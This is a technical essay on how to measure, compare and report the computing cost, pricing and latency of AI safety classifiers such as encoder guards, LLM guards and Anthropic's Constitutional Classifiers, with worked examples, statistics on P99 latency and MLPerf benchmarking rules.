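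A pipeline can do better than a language-model baseline on one measure and worse on another. An encoder classifier needs far less computation than an LLM, but renting a GPU for it that sits idle most of the day may cost more than calling a hosted LLM. A buyer needs to know the total cost of ownership, while a researcher who wants to know whether a method is more efficient should compare machine time, with each system running on hardware that suits it.

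### Renting a machine or paying per request

An operator who rents a machine pays by the hour, whether or not any requests arrive. The cost of each request is then

cost per request = hourly machine price ÷ (3,600 × requests per second × utilisation)

Here "requests per second" is the machine's throughput at full load, and utilisation is the share of that capacity the operator uses, averaged over all the hours it pays for. As an example with invented prices, suppose a GPU costs $3 an hour and runs the GLiNER Guard encoder at 193.6 requests per second, the rate from the encoder's load test. Suppose also that a hosted LLM costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, and that each check uses 400 input and 10 output tokens. The LLM then costs $44 per million requests at any volume.

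| Utilisation of the GPU | Requests per second | Encoder, cost per million requests | Hosted LLM, cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 193.6 | $4.30 | $44 |
| 50% | 96.8 | $8.61 | $44 |
| 10% | 19.4 | $43 | $44 |
| 5% | 9.7 | $86 | $44 |
| 1% | 1.9 | $430 | $44 |

The cost ranking of the encoder and the LLM reverses near 10% utilisation, which is about 19 requests per second or 1.6 million a day. Depending on the utilisation they assume, a developer and a competitor could truthfully describe the same encoder as ten times cheaper or ten times more expensive than the LLM.

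A faster encoder would not change the break-even volume, because the GPU costs $3 an hour either way. If the encoder handled twice as many requests per second, it would break even at 5% utilisation, which is still 19 requests per second. A small operator gains more from a cheaper machine. On a CPU server at $0.30 an hour, the break-even volume would be about 2 requests per second, provided the encoder could handle that rate.

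Few operators can keep a GPU fully used. If traffic in the busiest hour is four times the average, an operator who rents enough machines for that hour can't get above 25% average utilisation. Keeping a second machine in case the first fails doubles the break-even volume to 38 requests per second. The load test had a P99 latency of 900 ms, so a product with a stricter limit would get fewer requests per second from the same GPU.

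Some developers estimate cost by multiplying latency by the hourly price, as in the GuardChain comparison. This assumes that the machine handles one request at a time and never sits idle. For GLiNER Guard, 20 ms at $3 an hour comes to $17 per million requests. That is about four times the cost on a fully loaded GPU with batching, and a fifth of the cost at 5% utilisation.

The formula also applies to an LLM guard on the operator's own machine. At $3 an hour, a machine that constantly handles 50 requests per second, the highest rate in Uber's load test, would cost about $17 per million requests. Comparing a fully used, self-hosted encoder with an LLM bought per token mixes the effect of the model with the effect of how the operator pays for it. If the operator could host either system, the comparison should include a self-hosted LLM as well.

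### What an API estimate should include

The invented prices are close to real ones. In late September 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna, $0.01 per million cached input tokens, and $0.50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* listed the same three prices for Claude Haiku 5.5 at the start of December. At these prices, the check in the example costs $45 per million calls, though a real check is usually longer.

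| Contents of each call | Cost per million calls |
|---|---|
| 400-token message and 10-token verdict | $45 |
| The same, plus a 1,000-token policy at full price | $145 |
| The same, with the policy read from the cache | $55 |
| Cached policy, plus 250 tokens of reasoning | $180 |

The policy text goes into every call, so it can cost more than the message. Caching removes most of that expense, but only if calls arrive often enough. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes. If calls are so rare that the stored text always expires before the next one, caching raises the cost in the example from $145 to $170.

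Reasoning tokens are easy to overlook because a hosted model may not show them, but providers normally bill them as output. The table's figure of 250 tokens is realistic. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), an LLM reasoned before each verdict and wrote an average of 233 tokens when judging prompts and 250 when judging answers.

Several smaller items can also change the estimate:

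- Developers sometimes get a verdict in a fixed format by making the model call a "tool". Anthropic adds 286 to 406 input tokens to each such call on Haiku 5.5, or up to $41 per million calls if the cache doesn't cover them.
- Both companies halve their prices for work that can wait. This discount suits a company that screens a stored archive, but not one that has to check a prompt before answering it.
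- OpenAI charges double for its fast mode. A developer should take the latency and the price from the same service tier, and not combine the speed of the fast one with the price of the slow one.
- Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, which matters for a check that reads whole documents.
- Keeping the processing in one region can add 10% at either company.
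- If the software resends 3% of calls because they timed out or returned an unreadable verdict, the bill can rise by 3%.

Some providers offer free moderation endpoints, and OpenAI does not charge users who sign in with a ChatGPT account for its automatic safety reviews. A buyer can enter a price of zero in the comparison if the service covers the right kinds of harm and its usage limits are high enough. But the provider still pays for the machines, so the buyer can't judge the model's efficiency from that price. Prices above zero can also be a poor guide to efficiency, because a company with patient investors may sell below cost.

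### Prices need a date

LLM prices fall so quickly that a cost ratio can be out of date within months. The research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and estimated that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year (reported in Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The decline was fastest when a level of performance was new, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

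If the hosted LLM in the example became 13 times cheaper, it would cost $3.40 per million requests, less than the encoder costs on a fully utilised GPU at today's rent. At the slower rate, the LLM would cost $9.40, and the encoder would need 46% utilisation to break even. The slower rate is probably the better guide for safety checks, since LLMs have been able to do this screening for years.

Both rates are uncertain. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for AI's market cost, and none of the five benchmarks measures safety screening. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year and cites earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the benchmark and performance level.

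Prices can also rise within a product line. In 2025, Anthropic charged $0.25 per million input tokens for Haiku 3 and $0.80 for the newer Haiku 3.5. Haiku 5.5, at $0.10, is cheaper than both. A developer should therefore copy prices from the provider's pricing page on the day of the comparison and publish the date, exact model and service tier with the result.

### Why parameters and FLOPs are poor substitutes

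Parameter counts are a tempting substitute for prices because they don't go out of date. Minko and colleagues score guards by dividing average F1 by the base-2 logarithm of the parameter count. All three GLiNER Guard models score higher than every other guard in the comparison. The largest, Omni, has 209 million parameters and scores 2.78, while YuFeng-XGuard, with 8 billion, scores 2.63.

Taking the logarithm removes almost all of the difference in size. YuFeng-XGuard has 38 times as many parameters as Omni, but its score is divided by a number only 1.2 times as large (32.9 against 27.6). Doubling a model's size lowers its score by only 3 or 4%, which doesn't correspond to any cost an operator would pay.

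The ranking even depends on the unit we use to count parameters. If we count them individually, PromptGuard 2, a small encoder with an average F1 of 35.7, scores 1.35 and ShieldGemma scores 2.01. If we count them in millions, the order reverses, with PromptGuard 2 at 5.6 and ShieldGemma at 5.1.

Even without the logarithm, the number of parameters would be a poor guide to cost. WildGuard, for example, is slightly smaller than YuFeng-XGuard but much slower. Minko and colleagues call their score a proxy for parameter efficiency and leave a comparison of costs to future work, so treating the score as evidence of lower cost goes beyond what they claim.

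A FLOP count accounts for output length and unused parameters, but not for how efficiently the hardware can do the work. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion FLOPs for each token it reads or writes. But on an A100, writing a token for a single request takes about 160 times as much GPU time as reading one in a 1,000-token prompt.

The same problem affects estimates of how much AI work the world's chips can do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 index that rates chips by memory and communication between chips as well as FLOPs. By this index, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

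### Constitutional Classifiers and the "40 times" claim

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the few safety pipelines whose developers have published cost figures for several generations. They block jailbreaks meant to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An LLM generates the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of what is allowed and forbidden.

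The 2025 version has one classifier that reads the prompt and another that reads the answer. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the two classifiers together cost 23.7% as much as the main model. They calculated this overhead from Anthropic's API prices, not from measured machine time, using the token counts of 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges. These exchanges averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens.

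Readers can reproduce the figure for the classifiers' relative cost. The main model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, an average exchange cost 6.71 cents. Both classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which cost $0.80 per million input tokens. Using them to read the prompt and the answer cost 1.59 cents, or 23.8% of the main model's cost.

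The percentage depends heavily on the traffic and the price list:

| Exchange | Prices | Classifiers' cost as a share of the main model's |
|---|---|---|
| 19,323 tokens in, 607 out | Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.5 | 23.8% |
| 400 tokens in, 600 out | Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.5 | 7.9% |
| 19,323 tokens in, 607 out | Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, December 2026 | 4.5% |

Reading the long prompts made up 97% of the classifiers' cost. In a chat with short prompts and long answers, the same classifiers would have had a third of the overhead. The last row shows the overhead if Anthropic rebuilt the same design with its current models. It would be less than a fifth as large, without any improvement in the method.

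*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor and claims a 40-fold reduction in computation. It compares four systems. The "last generation" has separate classifiers for prompts and answers, like the 2025 version. The "exchange classifier" reads each answer together with its prompt, which makes disguised answers easier to recognise. The "two-stage cascade" uses a small classifier to decide which exchanges a larger one should read. The "production system" replaces the small classifier with a probe on the main model's activations.

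| System | Compute (last generation = 100) | Production system's saving over it | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 29-fold | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 43-fold | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8-fold | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | – | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

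The 40-fold figure is measured against the exchange classifier, the most expensive system in the table, which Cunningham and colleagues introduce in the same paper. An operator who ran the previous generation would cut costs 29-fold, and one who already had the cascade would cut them 8-fold. Cunningham and colleagues state the baseline in the abstract and publish the numbers for all three comparisons, so the claim is accurate, but a headline of only "40 times cheaper" would omit the baseline and the two smaller savings.

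The 3.5 is also easy to misread, because it is a percentage of the previous generation's compute, not the main model's. If the previous generation still had an overhead of 23.7%, the production system's overhead would be about 0.8%. This is only a rough estimate, because the previous generation in this table uses a different output classifier from the 2025 version and guards a different main model.

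Some of the saving comes from using a newer model. The exchange classifier is based on Claude Haiku 3.5, while the production system's second stage is based on Haiku 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues credit the updated second-stage classifier alone with a 3-fold reduction, although the other costs they report imply about 2.3-fold. With the same update, the exchange classifier would cost 14 to 18 times as much as the production system, instead of 43 times. The figure of 18 is consistent with how often the second stage runs. The probe costs almost nothing and sends 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, so the system costs about 1/18 as much as running the second stage on every exchange.

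The claim that the probe needs little compute is credible. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a similar probe on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 FLOPs per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier, a ratio of about 21,000. Software overhead would make the real ratio smaller, but the probe would still account for a tiny part of the total cost.

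### Did the cheaper system protect as well?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to hold refusals constant. They set the thresholds of the last generation and the exchange classifier so that each would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They set the threshold for the cascade's second stage in the same way, as if it ran alone. But on Anthropic's own traffic, the production system refuses about a third more requests than the exchange classifier (0.050% against 0.038%), or 120 more per million.

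They also compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which would be a 7.6-fold improvement. The improvement over the last generation in their own table is 1.5-fold. The 0.38% came from classifiers with a different constitution and represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

The researchers did not hold robustness constant, but they measured it by paying people to attack each system. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The production system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but one in 198,000 attempts and two in 226,000 are too few to tell which of two systems is safer. The four systems also guarded three different main models, and the questions and rewards changed during testing. The results give no sign that the cheaper system protects less well, but they don't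 show that it protects equally well.

### When mistakes cost more than computing

Some costs hardly depend on the number of requests. A classifier needs training data, retraining when the policy changes, and testing against new attacks. Sharma and colleagues paid $95,000 to the people who attacked an early version of their system. Spread over a billion requests, that is $95 per million, more than twice the cost of the hosted LLM in the first example, but over 100 billion requests it is less than a dollar per million.

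Human review may be the largest cost. Suppose a product receives 100 million requests a month, 0.1% of them harmful, and a moderator looks at every flagged text. Each review takes a minute and costs $0.50. The operator can use either the encoder, running on two GPUs in case one fails, or the hosted LLM. Both have the same recall, but the encoder wrongly flags 0.20% of harmless requests and the LLM 0.15%. The figures below are again invented.

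| Monthly cost | Encoder | Hosted LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $4,380 | $4,400 |
| Training, spread over two years | $2,000 | $0 |
| Maintenance | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Review of false alarms | $99,900 | $74,925 |
| Total | $110,280 | $80,325 |

The encoder's false-positive rate is 0.05 percentage points higher, which adds about $25,000 a month, almost six times either computing bill. The encoder would therefore be more expensive even if its GPUs were free. If it had the lower false-positive rate instead, it would be cheaper by a similar amount, and the computing bill would again hardly matter.

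Even on a full GPU, the encoder's saving of about $40 per million requests pays for only 80 reviews. An increase of 0.008 percentage points in the false-positive rate would cancel it out. Few safety benchmarks have enough harmless texts to detect a difference that small.

Many products block flagged messages automatically and review only a sample. This makes review much cheaper, but some users whose messages are wrongly blocked complain or leave. An operator can estimate the cost of these mistakes by counting the support requests and cancellations that follow them.

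Computing costs matter more when each check is expensive. At 2025 prices, Sharma and colleagues' classifiers cost about $15,900 per million exchanges because the prompts were so long. If the previous generation of classifiers in the 2026 comparison cost the same, the exchange classifier would cost about $23,900 and the production system about $560. Reviewing the production system's 120 extra refusals per million at $0.50 each would cost $60, far less than the roughly $23,000 saved on computing.

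The cost of missed harm is harder to estimate. If one million requests include 1,000 harmful ones, a drop in recall from 90% to 88% means 20 more misses. A $40 saving on computing is worthwhile only if those misses cost less than $2 each on average. That might be true of mild insults. For instructions that help someone build a weapon, an average is of little use, because a single miss could do more damage than all the others together. An operator facing that kind of risk should first set a minimum recall for such requests, then compare costs only among the systems that meet that minimum.

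## How should the measurements be analysed and reported?

The same accurate timings can support very different conclusions, depending on which configuration the developer quotes, how they average the results, and how many requests they timed. A developer who settles these choices before the test can't pick the most flattering option afterwards.

### "Up to" and average speedups

"Up to 16 times faster" means the best configuration tested was about 16 times as fast. GLiGuard's latency speedup over the same baseline was only 6.6 times on the longest inputs. Writing "6.6 to 16.6 times, depending on input length" would add only a few words, and operators with long prompts would know what to expect.

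Picking the best result also tends to exaggerate the speedup. If a developer tests ten configurations that all have a true speedup of 5, and each measurement has a random error of about 10%, the largest measurement will be about 5.8 on average. Timing the winning configuration again removes this bias, because the new measurement is as likely to fall below 5 as above it.

The choice of a baseline's time can have a similar effect. *Reflex-Guard* takes its baseline times from earlier work and gives ranges of 255 to 400 ms for Llama Guard models and 300 to 723 ms for SafeDecoding, a method that changes how the main model writes its answer. Its final comparison uses the lowest time for Llama Guard 2 (255 ms) but the highest for SafeDecoding (723 ms). Logistic regression takes 48.92 ms, so its speedup over SafeDecoding is 14.8 if SafeDecoding takes 723 ms and 6.1 if it takes 300 ms.

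Averaging speedups can make each of two systems look faster than the other. Suppose system A is 10 times as fast as system B on one text and 0.1 times as fast on another. A's average speedup over B is 5.05. If A becomes the baseline, B's speedups are 0.1 and 10, which also average 5.05. The geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* ratios, avoids this contradiction and is 1 in both directions here.

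However, the geometric mean is not always the right summary. Suppose a new system takes 10 ms on each of 90 short texts and 1,000 ms on each of 10 long ones, while the baseline takes 100 ms on every text.

| Summary | Speedup of the new system |
|---|---|
| Ratio of medians | 10 |
| Arithmetic mean of the speedups on each text | 9.0 |
| Geometric mean of the speedups on each text | 6.3 |
| Ratio of total times | 0.92 |
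| Ratio of P99s | 0.1 |

A company that screens a stored archive should use total time, because it pays for the whole job. In this example, the new system would take 9% longer. The developer of a live product should report both the ratio of medians and the ratio of P99s, because one in ten users would wait ten times as long even though most would wait a tenth as long.

Ratios for individual requests show which texts the new system handles well. The developer should group them by text length or language, and use the geometric mean if they need a single number for a group. But an operator can't use a geometric mean of 6.3 to work out how long any user waits or how many machines to rent.

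### Four latencies for one filter

*Reflex-Guard* reports enough detail to show how much the choice of summary matters. The table compares four latencies for the logistic regression version of Reflex-Guard with the 255 ms for Llama Guard 2.

| Summary | Latency (ms) | 255 ms divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two components | 37.97 | 6.7 |
| End-to-end median | 40.85 | 6.2 |
| End-to-end mean | 53.17 | 4.8 |
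| End-to-end P99 | 325.80 | 0.8 |

The last ratio is not a real speedup, because *Reflex-Guard* reports the 255 ms as a mean. Comparing slow requests would also require Llama Guard 2's P99.

The component total leaves out data conversion, scheduling delays on the GPU and pauses while the software frees memory. These add little time to a typical request but a lot to a few. Four or five requests taking about 326 ms each would be enough to raise the mean 12 ms above the median.

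The abstract of *Reflex-Guard* reports 95.9% recall at "37.6 ms end-to-end latency", but the recall is from the HistGradientBoosting version and the latency is from the LightGBM version. The recall figure is hardly affected, since LightGBM's is 95.8%. The latency figure is a larger problem because 37.6 ms is the total for LightGBM's components. LightGBM's end-to-end latency has a median of 41.71 ms and a mean of 54.88 ms.

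*Reflex-Guard* also combines speed and accuracy into one score by dividing recall by the base-2 logarithm of the latency plus one. This score, like GLiNER Guard's score for parameter efficiency, depends on the unit used. Logistic regression scores 1.41 times as high as Llama Guard 2 when latency is in milliseconds, and 4.7 times as high when it is in seconds.

### How many requests does a P99 need?

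The paper reports a lower P99 for LightGBM (284.73 ms) than for logistic regression (325.80 ms), but this difference could easily be chance. The logistic regression P99 comes from 100 requests, so it depends almost entirely on the slowest one or two. There is also a 37% chance (0.99^100) that all 100 requests in such a test are faster than the true P99.

The table shows how precisely a test can locate the true P99, with about 95% confidence, if slow requests occur independently of each other.

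| Requests timed | Expected number slower than the P99 | Where the true P99 probably lies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | above the 4th-slowest request, with no upper limit |
| 1,000 | 10 | between the 17th- and the 4th-slowest |
| 10,000 | 100 | between the 120th- and the 81st-slowest |

A test needs at least 299 requests to have a 95% chance of including one slower than the true P99. With 100 requests, a developer should report the median and the slowest time, and leave out the P99.

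*MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), which set out the original rules of an industry benchmark for AI speed, gives a formula for the number of requests:

requests = *z*² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ margin²

Here *p* is the percentile as a fraction, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence or 2.58 for 99%. The margin is the acceptable error in the percentile. MLPerf chose 99% confidence and a margin of 0.05 percentage points, so it needs 262,742 requests to place a reported P99 between the 98.95th and 99.05th percentiles.

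Most developers of safety checks can accept a larger error. With 95% confidence and a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points, the formula requires about 9,500 requests, which take about eight minutes at 20 requests per second. Higher percentiles need much longer tests. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025) uses the 99.9th percentile for safety-critical driving tasks and accepts runs that last about a day.

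### Repeated runs, alternated order and failures

Even a long test can give an unreliable result if it consists of a single run. Another program on the machine, a hot processor or a different memory layout can slow down thousands of requests in a row. *Reflex-Guard* lists mean latencies in two tables, probably from separate runs, and they disagree:

| Classifier | Mean in the latency table (ms) | Mean in the efficiency table (ms) |
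|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 53.17 | 48.92 |
| LightGBM | 54.88 | 65.24 |
| HistGradientBoosting | 69.81 | 52.87 |
| XGBoost | 85.90 | 56.85 |

LightGBM is 15 ms faster than HistGradientBoosting in one table and 12 ms slower in the other. The paper concludes from the second table that HistGradientBoosting is both faster and more accurate, so LightGBM is not worth choosing. The first table contradicts the claim about speed. Several runs of each classifier would have shown whether either is reliably faster.

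The order of the runs matters too, because a machine can slow down as it heats up. Suppose two equally fast systems, A and B, take 100 ms per request at first, and each run is 5 ms slower than the one before. In the order AABB, A averages 102.5 ms and B averages 112.5 ms, so A looks about 10% faster. In the order ABBA, both average 107.5 ms, because this order cancels a steady drift. Over many runs, a random order also protects against less regular changes.

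The developer can then calculate an interval for the speedup with a method called the bootstrap. A program randomly draws as many requests as were timed, with repeats allowed, and calculates the speedup for this sample. It repeats the process, say, 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Each bootstrap draw should keep the two systems' times for the same text together, because long texts tend to be slow on both. If the test had several runs, the bootstrap should draw whole runs first and then requests within them, because the requests in a run share whatever slowed it down. An interval from five runs is rough, but still better than one from a single run. The bootstrap can't add slow requests that the test never recorded, so it doesn't make a P99 from 100 requests reliable.

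The results should also include failed requests. Suppose 2% of requests to an LLM guard time out after one second. The P99 is then at least one second, but it might appear to be 200 ms if the developer drops the failed requests.

Failures also change how well the guard protects the product, because the product must still handle messages that get no verdict. If a guard with 95% recall fails on 2% of messages and the product lets those messages through, recall falls to 93.1%. If the product blocks them instead, a 1% false-positive rate rises to almost 3%. The developer should state which policy the test used and apply the same one to both systems.

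### What MLPerf fixes in advance

MLPerf Inference is a benchmark whose rules settle many of these choices before anyone runs a test. The non-profit consortium MLCommons sets the rules, and companies submit results for their own hardware and software. The tests cover tasks such as summarisation, coding and recommendation, not safety screening, so a developer of a safety check can use the rules but not the results.

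The rules require speed to be measured under set accuracy targets, latency limits and traffic patterns. In the "server" scenario, requests arrive at random, and the result is the highest request rate the system can sustain within the latency limit. In the "offline" scenario, all requests are available at the start, and the result is throughput. A newer "interactive" scenario has tighter latency limits.

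MLCommons (2026) describes a test for version 6.0 that uses OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. To qualify, a system must reach 82.92% on a set of mathematics problems, 74.95% on science questions and 84.68% on coding tasks. In the server scenario, the 99th-percentile time to the first token must be at most 3 seconds, and later tokens may take at most 80 ms each. In the interactive scenario, the limits are 2 seconds and 15 ms. The same kind of rule would work for safety checks with a limit of 100 ms, since 3 seconds is far too long for most of them.

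This test measures accuracy on hard problems and speed on a different task, summarising medical articles. A company could therefore use an accurate setup for the first and a faster, less accurate one for the second. MLCommons added two checks to prevent this. One measures accuracy on the science questions with the system in its speed-test mode. The other requires the average output in the speed test to be within 10% of the reference length. A similar rule for safety checks would have ruled out the two-token cap on WildGuard in the Protect test.

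MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes two benchmark divisions. In the closed division, everyone must use the same model, so differences come from the hardware and serving software. The open division allows other models and retraining. A comparison between an encoder and an LLM guard would belong in the open division, because the models differ. To measure how much of a speedup comes from better serving, a developer also needs a closed comparison that runs the same guard on the old and new software.

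One of the original 2019 rules that suits safety checks is that, in the server scenario, the official result was the lowest of a system's five runs, whereas an "up to" figure gives the highest. The rules also allowed companies to leave preprocessing out of the timing because different devices receive their inputs in different forms, but that exemption would be a mistake for safety checks.

Companies can report benchmark results selectively even when the benchmark has strict rules. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel each emphasised the results that suited them after MLPerf version 6.0, and that differences in systems, models and scenarios made the results only partly comparable. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require any published comparison to identify differences in version, division, scenario and number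 of chips, and forbid comparing MLPerf results with results from outside the benchmark.

A speedup can also be smaller once we account for the resources used. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports NVIDIA's claim that its newest hardware performs 2.5 to 3.7 times as well as the previous generation. It also lists the new hardware as consuming 2,300 watts and the old 1,400. By these figures, performance per watt is 1.5 to 2.3 times as high.

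In March 2026, MLCommons released a first version of MLPerf Endpoints, which replaces single results with latency profiles across many levels of traffic.

### The Artificial Analysis guardrail benchmark

The benchmark by Artificial Analysis is the closest thing to an independent speed test of the safety checks themselves. It timed each guard on the same 450 prompts, 150 from each of three public datasets, after 20 warm-up requests that didn't count. It sent one request at a time and recorded the time until the full response was ready. All the models ran in vLLM or SGLang on NVIDIA's B200-class GPUs except OpenAI's omni-moderation, which is available only as a hosted service. Its times therefore include network delay and can't be compared directly with the others.

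Artificial Analysis partnered with NVIDIA on the benchmark, which tests NVIDIA's own Nemotron Content Safety models, but says it carried out the analysis independently. It published every prompt it used and ran each specialised guard according to its developer's documentation, so other researchers can check for favouritism.

At least one choice in the method disadvantages an NVIDIA model. Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard writes its verdict before the categories of harm, so timing the full response on harmful prompts makes it look slower than it would be in a product that needs only the verdict. Vendors are also involved in MLPerf, where employees of Dell and AMD co-chair the inference working group, according to MLCommons' April 2026 announcement of version 6.0. Fixed rules and published settings protect a comparison better than excluding vendors, who often pay for such tests or supply the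 expertise.

The results are most useful for choosing an LLM baseline, because the guards ran on fast hardware with proper serving software. They don't show how much faster an encoder classifier would be, because Artificial Analysis hosted no encoder classifiers. The ranking could also change under load, since the benchmark sends one request at a time.

Artificial Analysis reports average latency, which is sensible for a test of 450 requests because the true 99th-percentile latency could be anywhere between the slowest and the tenth-slowest. But an operator with a strict latency limit also needs to know about slow requests, and would have to run a longer test to measure them.

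### What to put in the report

A report should state where the timing starts and ends. Without that, results can't be compared, according to *LLM Benchmarking Profiles* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard.

The table below lists what a report should contain. The examples describe an invented encoder, advertised as "up to 40 times faster than LLM guards", and an invented LLM baseline called Guard-8B. The 40-fold figure came from a test on the shortest texts in which Guard-8B wrote a full explanation.

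| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Systems and outputs | Encoder, verdict only; Guard-8B, one-token verdict |
| Hardware and software | One A100 for each system, 16-bit precision; TensorRT for the encoder, vLLM with prefix caching for Guard-8B |
| Texts | Prompts from a customer-service chatbot; median 300 tokens, P99 2,000 |
| Traffic | 20 requests per second, arriving at random |
| Start and end of timing | Arrival at the server to usable verdict, including tokenization |
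| Size of the test | Five runs of 10,000 requests per system, in alternating order |
| Median latency | 12 and 36 ms; speedup 3.0 (95% interval 2.8 to 3.2) |
| P99 latency | 30 and 105 ms; speedup 3.5 (95% interval 3.1 to 4.0) |
| Failures | None for the encoder, 0.1% for Guard-8B; counted as over the latency limit, and the messages blocked |
| Protection | Recall of 91% and 92% on 2,000 harmful prompts, both at a 1% false-positive rate; within the margin set beforehand |
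| Effect on the user's wait | First text after 432 instead of 456 ms, or 1.06 times as fast |

If the developer also claims a lower cost, the report needs the machine's price, its utilisation and the date. The full table can go in an appendix or on a model card. The headline claim then needs only two sentences:

"On an A100 at 20 requests per second, our encoder screened customer-service prompts in a median of 12 ms, compared with 36 ms for Guard-8B giving a one-token verdict in vLLM. With both set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts, our encoder caught 91% of harmful prompts and Guard-8B caught 92%."
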